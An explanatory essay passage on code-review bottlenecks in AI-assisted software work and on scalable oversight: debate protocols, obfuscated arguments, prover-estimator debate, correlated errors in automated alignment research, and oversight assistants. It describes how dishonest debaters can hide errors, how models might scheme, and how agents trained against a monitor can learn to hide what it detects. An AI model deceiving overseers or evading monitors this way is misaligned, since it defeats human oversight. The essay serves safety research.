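Demirer and colleagues explain this with an economic model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It ranges from zero, where the inputs must be used in fixed proportions and more of one is useless without more of the other, to infinity, where either can fully replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

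Suppose code and human effort matter equally at some step. With an elasticity of 0.25, the model's formula is:

output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code coming from the step before and H is the human effort, both relative to their starting levels. The −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If human effort stays the same, more code raises output as follows:

| Elasticity | Twice as much code | Ten times as much code | Unlimited code |
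|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |
| Infinite | 50% | 450% | No limit |

At 0.25, doubling the code gives most of the possible gain. After that, only more human effort, or more productive human effort, makes much difference. The model applies this limit at every step, so the losses accumulate before a release.

We can't tell from a low elasticity whether b is above 1. If every change needs exactly half an hour of human review, b is 1, but the elasticity is zero because more code is useless without more reviewing time. The same bottleneck would appear if review became harder as systems grew, which would put b above 1.

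The estimate also includes losses unrelated to review. A tool that writes ten lines where a person would write two increases the first measure in the table without producing anything more to ship. Some projects never need a release. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship weeks or months after somebody writes it, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so part of the gap may come from this delay and close in later data.

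Chen and Stratton's results show how quickly such findings can change. They measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved in the work-tracking program Jira. Jellyfish reported that a preliminary version of their study showed no significant increase in features shipped. In the August version, they found no significant increase in resolved tasks after firms adopted agents, and concluded that any increase was no larger than 12%. In the November version, they estimated the increase at 13.7%, just above that limit. Woodruff says the researchers call this result borderline. The additional months, in which firms had better models and more practice with them, may explain the difference, and so may the change in the sample.

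Other data show code accumulating before it reaches users. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites figures from CircleCI, a build and test service, on 28 million automated runs. Activity had grown enormously on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes, but was flat or falling on the main version. O'Reilly also quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

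Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps improving at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These are model results, and the first scenario may be too pessimistic because AI reviewers improved so much during 2026. Still, the difference gives companies a strong reason to speed up review. The easiest way to do that is to review less carefully, and approval times would improve whether companies did that or found a faster way to review with the same care.

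How much AI has raised productivity therefore depends on what one counts. AI has clearly increased how much code people produce, but estimates of the increase range from 44% to 17 times. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including people who hardly use the agents, while Demirer and colleagues follow individual adopters.

The evidence also supports the claim that teams complete more changes. At the company with the doubling target, merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold. However, a merged pull request is weaker evidence of useful work than it used to be if nobody has read it closely.

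Releases on GitHub rose by about 30% and resolved tasks at firms by 14%, which doesn't support the claim that AI has doubled the software that organisations deliver. These data end before the newest models appeared. Even a release may be of little use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of the new apps in their first three months was no higher than it had been for earlier apps.

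## What this means for human oversight of AI

People who use AI agents for research, purchasing or running computer systems have to decide whether the agents' work is good and safe, much as code reviewers do. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too hard to check directly. The LessWrong post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that limited time is a more central problem than actions too subtle for any human to understand, though discussions of scalable oversight often concern such actions. According to the post, people could understand any one of an agent's actions given enough time, but they can't spend that much time on all of them.

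If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a week, ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week have about 14 seconds to check each action. Doubling the number of agents would halve that time. One reviewer could need a day to work out whether a single pull request hides a deliberate security flaw.

Reviewers catch fewer subtle problems when they have less time for each action. The post suggests that if larger models can learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to train them on fewer, more careful human judgements. It also distinguishes low throughput, where reviewers produce too few judgements, from high latency, where the judgements arrive too late. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but an agent that waits a day for approval of every risky action is still slow.

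### How debate narrows a dispute

Debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to reduce the human time each decision takes. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them by judging one small claim.

For example, an agent has processed 1,024 transactions. One AI system, Alice, defends the final balance, and another, Bob, disputes it. They agree on the opening balance. Alice states the balance after transaction 512. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half, and if Bob rejects it, there must be a mistake in the first half. They then do the same with the half still in dispute. If the mistake is in transaction 700, the debate goes like this:

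| Round | Alice states the balance after transaction | Bob | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Accepts | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Rejects | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Accepts | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Rejects | 641 to 704 |
| … | | | |
| 10 | 699 | Accepts | 700 |

After ten halvings, Alice and Bob agree on the balance before transaction 700 and disagree on the balance after it. The judge reads that transaction and sees who is right. If the ledger were correct and Bob were lying, the debate would end at a transaction the agent had recorded correctly, and Bob would lose. A ledger of a million transactions needs 20 halvings, but the judge still reads only one transaction.

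A computer could check this ledger without a judge. Debate is more useful when some steps need human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract protects the client. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the number of human judgements can stay constant for tasks whose solutions people could check by reading a complete written justification. In one version, Alice writes the whole justification, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The exponent b is 0 for human judgements, while the debaters' computation grows slightly faster than the length of the justification.

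*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a task takes 1,024 elementary logical operations, the judge reads 10 bits to learn which operation one debater disputes and 3 more to check it. Doubling the task adds one bit, so the reading grows with the logarithm of the task's size, more slowly than any power law with a positive exponent.

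This logarithmic result covers every problem in PSPACE, the class that includes checking whether several interacting agents obey a rule. So in principle, state explosion in a multi-agent system need not add much to the human effort of checking it. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who do the computation that the judge avoids. It is not yet known whether real language models could debate this efficiently. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since a person may need an hour of background reading to understand one disputed step.

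### What debate requires

The argument has to break down into steps that a person can judge, and the 2023 result also requires that the debaters can write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short. Similarly, an engineer may recognise a bad design at a glance but need fifty pages to explain to a beginner why it is bad.

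The judge also has to be right about the small claims. The 2023 paper allows some randomness in human judgements, as long as the final answer isn't too sensitive to them. It measures this sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every question put to the judge, the chance that the final answer is "yes" shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgements is proportional to K², so it stays constant if K does. But b is 1 if K grows with the square root of the task's length, and 2 if K grows in proportion to the length.

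The number of human judgements can be constant and still be very large. With K equal to 1, the paper's protocol needs about 20 million to settle one disputed step. The constants behind that figure come from a proof, so a practical version could probably use far fewer. Mistakes that most people share are a harder problem, because asking more people doesn't remove them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges are consistently wrong on some questions.

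*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate also needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. Even a truthful debater of equal ability can lose if it can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

Adding up the transactions can easily reveal a mistake in a ledger, but a mistake in an argument can be much harder to find. *Debate update* reports experiments with human debaters in which the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

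They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Alice falsely claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no such factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so at least one part of Alice's argument must be false. But if Bob could reliably tell which part to attack, and do the same at each later split, he could factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

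Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different and is much easier to check. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been studying. For all of these, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

A long honest argument is vulnerable for the same reason. If it has 1,024 steps, a dishonest opponent can claim that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which would make it 64% likely that at least one is wrong. To reject this claim, the judge would have to distinguish a step that is certainly right from one that is 99.9% likely to be right. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

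They conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't make its conclusion wrong. The ledger is small enough, because Bob can check all 1,024 transactions and show the judge the wrong one. Obfuscation becomes a problem when the argument is too large for even the debaters to search.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

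*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim Bob misjudged and say whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

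If Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, so Alice earns little reward.

An honest Alice could lose in the same way if the conclusion depended on every one of many uncertain subclaims, so the method needs a stable argument. A number ρ (rho) measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε (epsilon) of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. The method rejects some correct arguments because they are unstable, but this is safer than accepting incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that debaters could use proof-checking software to prove mathematical claims, where every step matters, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

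An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and the researchers have since fixed it. The corrected theorem still guarantees right answers only for most questions, which is a serious limitation if one wrong answer could be disastrous. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation with a simpler protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on every question.

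In one example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. If she says that 66 papers do and there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by checking a single paper at random. If she says that only 50 do, one false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice then loses.

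If each paper's reliability also depended on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, there would be 9,801 pieces in all. Each debate would still have at least a one-in-sixteen chance of exposing a false conclusion, so 47 debates would expose it with 95% probability. With q subclaims at each split, the exponent for the number of debates is:

b = log(ρ) / log(q)

Here ρ is about 4 and q is 99, so b is about 0.3. If the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, ρ equals q and b is 1, as in the ledger, where each halving has q = 2 and ρ = 2. If Bob chose the halves at random, finding the mistake would take on the order of 2^10 = 1,024 debates, so debate would not reduce the verification effort.

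Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. This limit applies to the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask. If Bob can predict the judge's answers well enough to check every step alone, the judge may still have to check only one step. Human effort would then stay constant while computation grew in proportion to the size of the argument.

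Chen and colleagues use the same kind of robustness to avoid debate. One AI presents its work, and a person checks a random sample of the judgements it relied on. If the result could be wrong only when more than 1% of those judgements were wrong, about 300 random checks would usually be enough, as 300 test runs are for a whole system. The full method includes ways to stop the AI from changing its answers once it knows which ones the person will check. Asking several people the same question can make a result more robust. But if a single wrong judgement could change the result, somebody has to check them all.

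### Reaching agreement with many agents

Debate assumes that the judge and the debaters are dealing with the same question. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication people and AI agents need before they agree about what they are trying to achieve. There are N participants, including at least one person, and M objectives. Each objective has at most D possible situations to consider. The participants exchange messages until their estimates for every objective differ by no more than ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ (delta). Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to:

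M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

| What doubles | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Situations per objective (D) | 2 times | Unchanged |
| Objectives (M) | 2 times | 8 times |
| Participants (N) | 4 times | 128 times |

Much of the exponent of 7 comes from keeping the overall chance of failure fixed. To do this, the participants have to reduce each pair's chance of failure to δ/N². Because the formula divides by δ², replacing δ with δ/N² contributes a factor of N⁴. Requiring the same assurance from a larger system can therefore raise the exponent.

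The formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that real systems need this many messages. Nayebi also gives a lower bound, which rules out a general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large. The number of situations may be the more serious obstacle in practice. It grows exponentially as a task gains settings, as the number of states in a program does, and exchanging that many messages would soon be infeasible. Nayebi finds further exponential slowdowns when agents have limited computing power and messages are noisy.

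Much of this difficulty depends on the participants starting with different beliefs. Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's earlier result that two agents with the same initial beliefs need a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. Developers could try to give agents similar initial beliefs by training them on a shared specification. They could also check each agent against that specification instead of requiring every pair to agree. Nayebi's bounds are a good reason to design systems this way, but they count messages rather than human hours, so they can't give a value of b for verification effort.

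### When the evidence shares its errors

AI companies increasingly use agents for safety research, including research on whether the next generation of agents will be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The people who train the agents reward research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

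The paper emphasizes errors that several pieces of evidence share. In its example, an agent writes ten papers, each concluding that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten relied on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 5%, about half a million times higher. More papers relying on the same assumption would hardly reduce this risk, just as more AI code reviewers hardly help if they all miss the same bugs.

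Checking every pair of papers for shared errors wouldn't be enough either, because errors can be related across a group of papers even when no two papers' errors are. Suppose two coin tosses decide whether three papers are wrong. The first is wrong if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the coins match. Any two of the papers are statistically independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of papers, so in theory the effort of checking for shared errors could too. In practice, researchers can look for the few assumptions that many papers share, which takes much less work but may miss some shared errors.

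Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate can't yet combine evidence like this, because they mostly treat an argument as a chain of deductions. Prover-estimator debate partly does this, since Bob estimates how likely each combination of subclaims is to be true. But his computation is proportional to q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so each additional subclaim multiplies it by more than eight. For ten subclaims, q × 2^(3q) is over ten billion. Bob also considers only one group of subclaims at a time, so he could miss an assumption shared by evidence in different branches of the argument.

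As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that let another agent predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read and fewer relationships to consider, but they would have to trust that the first agent had left out nothing important.

### From code to questions about safety

Debate works best when it ends in a fact somebody can look up. In an example from the prover-estimator paper, one AI has written a pull request and another says one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a call to an outside library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses. The judge can settle this in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

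Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". They count writing code for an experiment as crisp. Whether a model is scheming is a fuzzy question, and people may consistently get it wrong. A debate about it might end with the claim that an experiment on a small model is relevant to a much larger one. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and no test would settle it. Breaking the question down still helps if the remaining judgements are easier than the original, but nobody has established how often they are.

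Software companies can learn from failures by releasing a change to a few users, watching for problems and undoing it if needed. But developers can't safely find out whether a powerful agent would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well it predicts behaviour in situations they can't test. Findings about software should therefore transfer best to safety questions that people can turn into tests or precise rules, such as whether an agent ever deleted a file without permission.

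Properties of a whole population of agents are harder to break down. The groups of nine agents wasted different amounts of capacity even though each agent behaved the same way on average, so claims about single agents may not settle a claim about the group. A debate can instead divide the record of a run by time. If Alice claims that a service received 400 requests on Tuesday and Bob claims 401, they can keep halving the period in dispute until they disagree about a single request. But this only works for events that have already happened. A claim that the agents will never overload the service covers every future run, so checking it requires a proof or a sample of realistic tests.

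### AI oversight assistants

Developers can also train AI assistants for oversight tasks, such as searching agents' records for dishonest behaviour or looking for requests that make a model give dangerous advice. These tasks suit automation because finding a problem can take far more work than confirming it. An assistant might try a million requests before one makes a coding agent insert a security flaw, but an engineer could confirm the flaw in a few minutes. Most of the growth in verification effort would then be in computation, as with automated tests.

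When an assistant reports no problems, the system might be safe, or the assistant might have missed something. Developers can estimate how much an assistant misses by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version of this test for research, in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with help from agents. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the measured success rate could be too high.

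Developers also must decide whether to use an assistant's verdicts to train the agents it oversees. This could remove many problems early but also teach the agents to hide what the assistant detects, as can happen when developers train coding models only on tests. Developers could keep one assistant out of training and use it only for audits. Giving it separate evidence, such as a record of every command the agents ran, would make shared blind spots less likely.

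An assistant's report is useful for human oversight only if it helps people understand the system. Developers could test this by asking people to predict what an agent will do in new situations, with and without the assistant's help. The LessWrong post suggests studying how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for example when people search code for hidden security flaws. Researchers could run such a study on codebases of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines, and record how many hours people need to find the same share of planted flaws with an assistant's help. They could then estimate b for human effort at a fixed standard.
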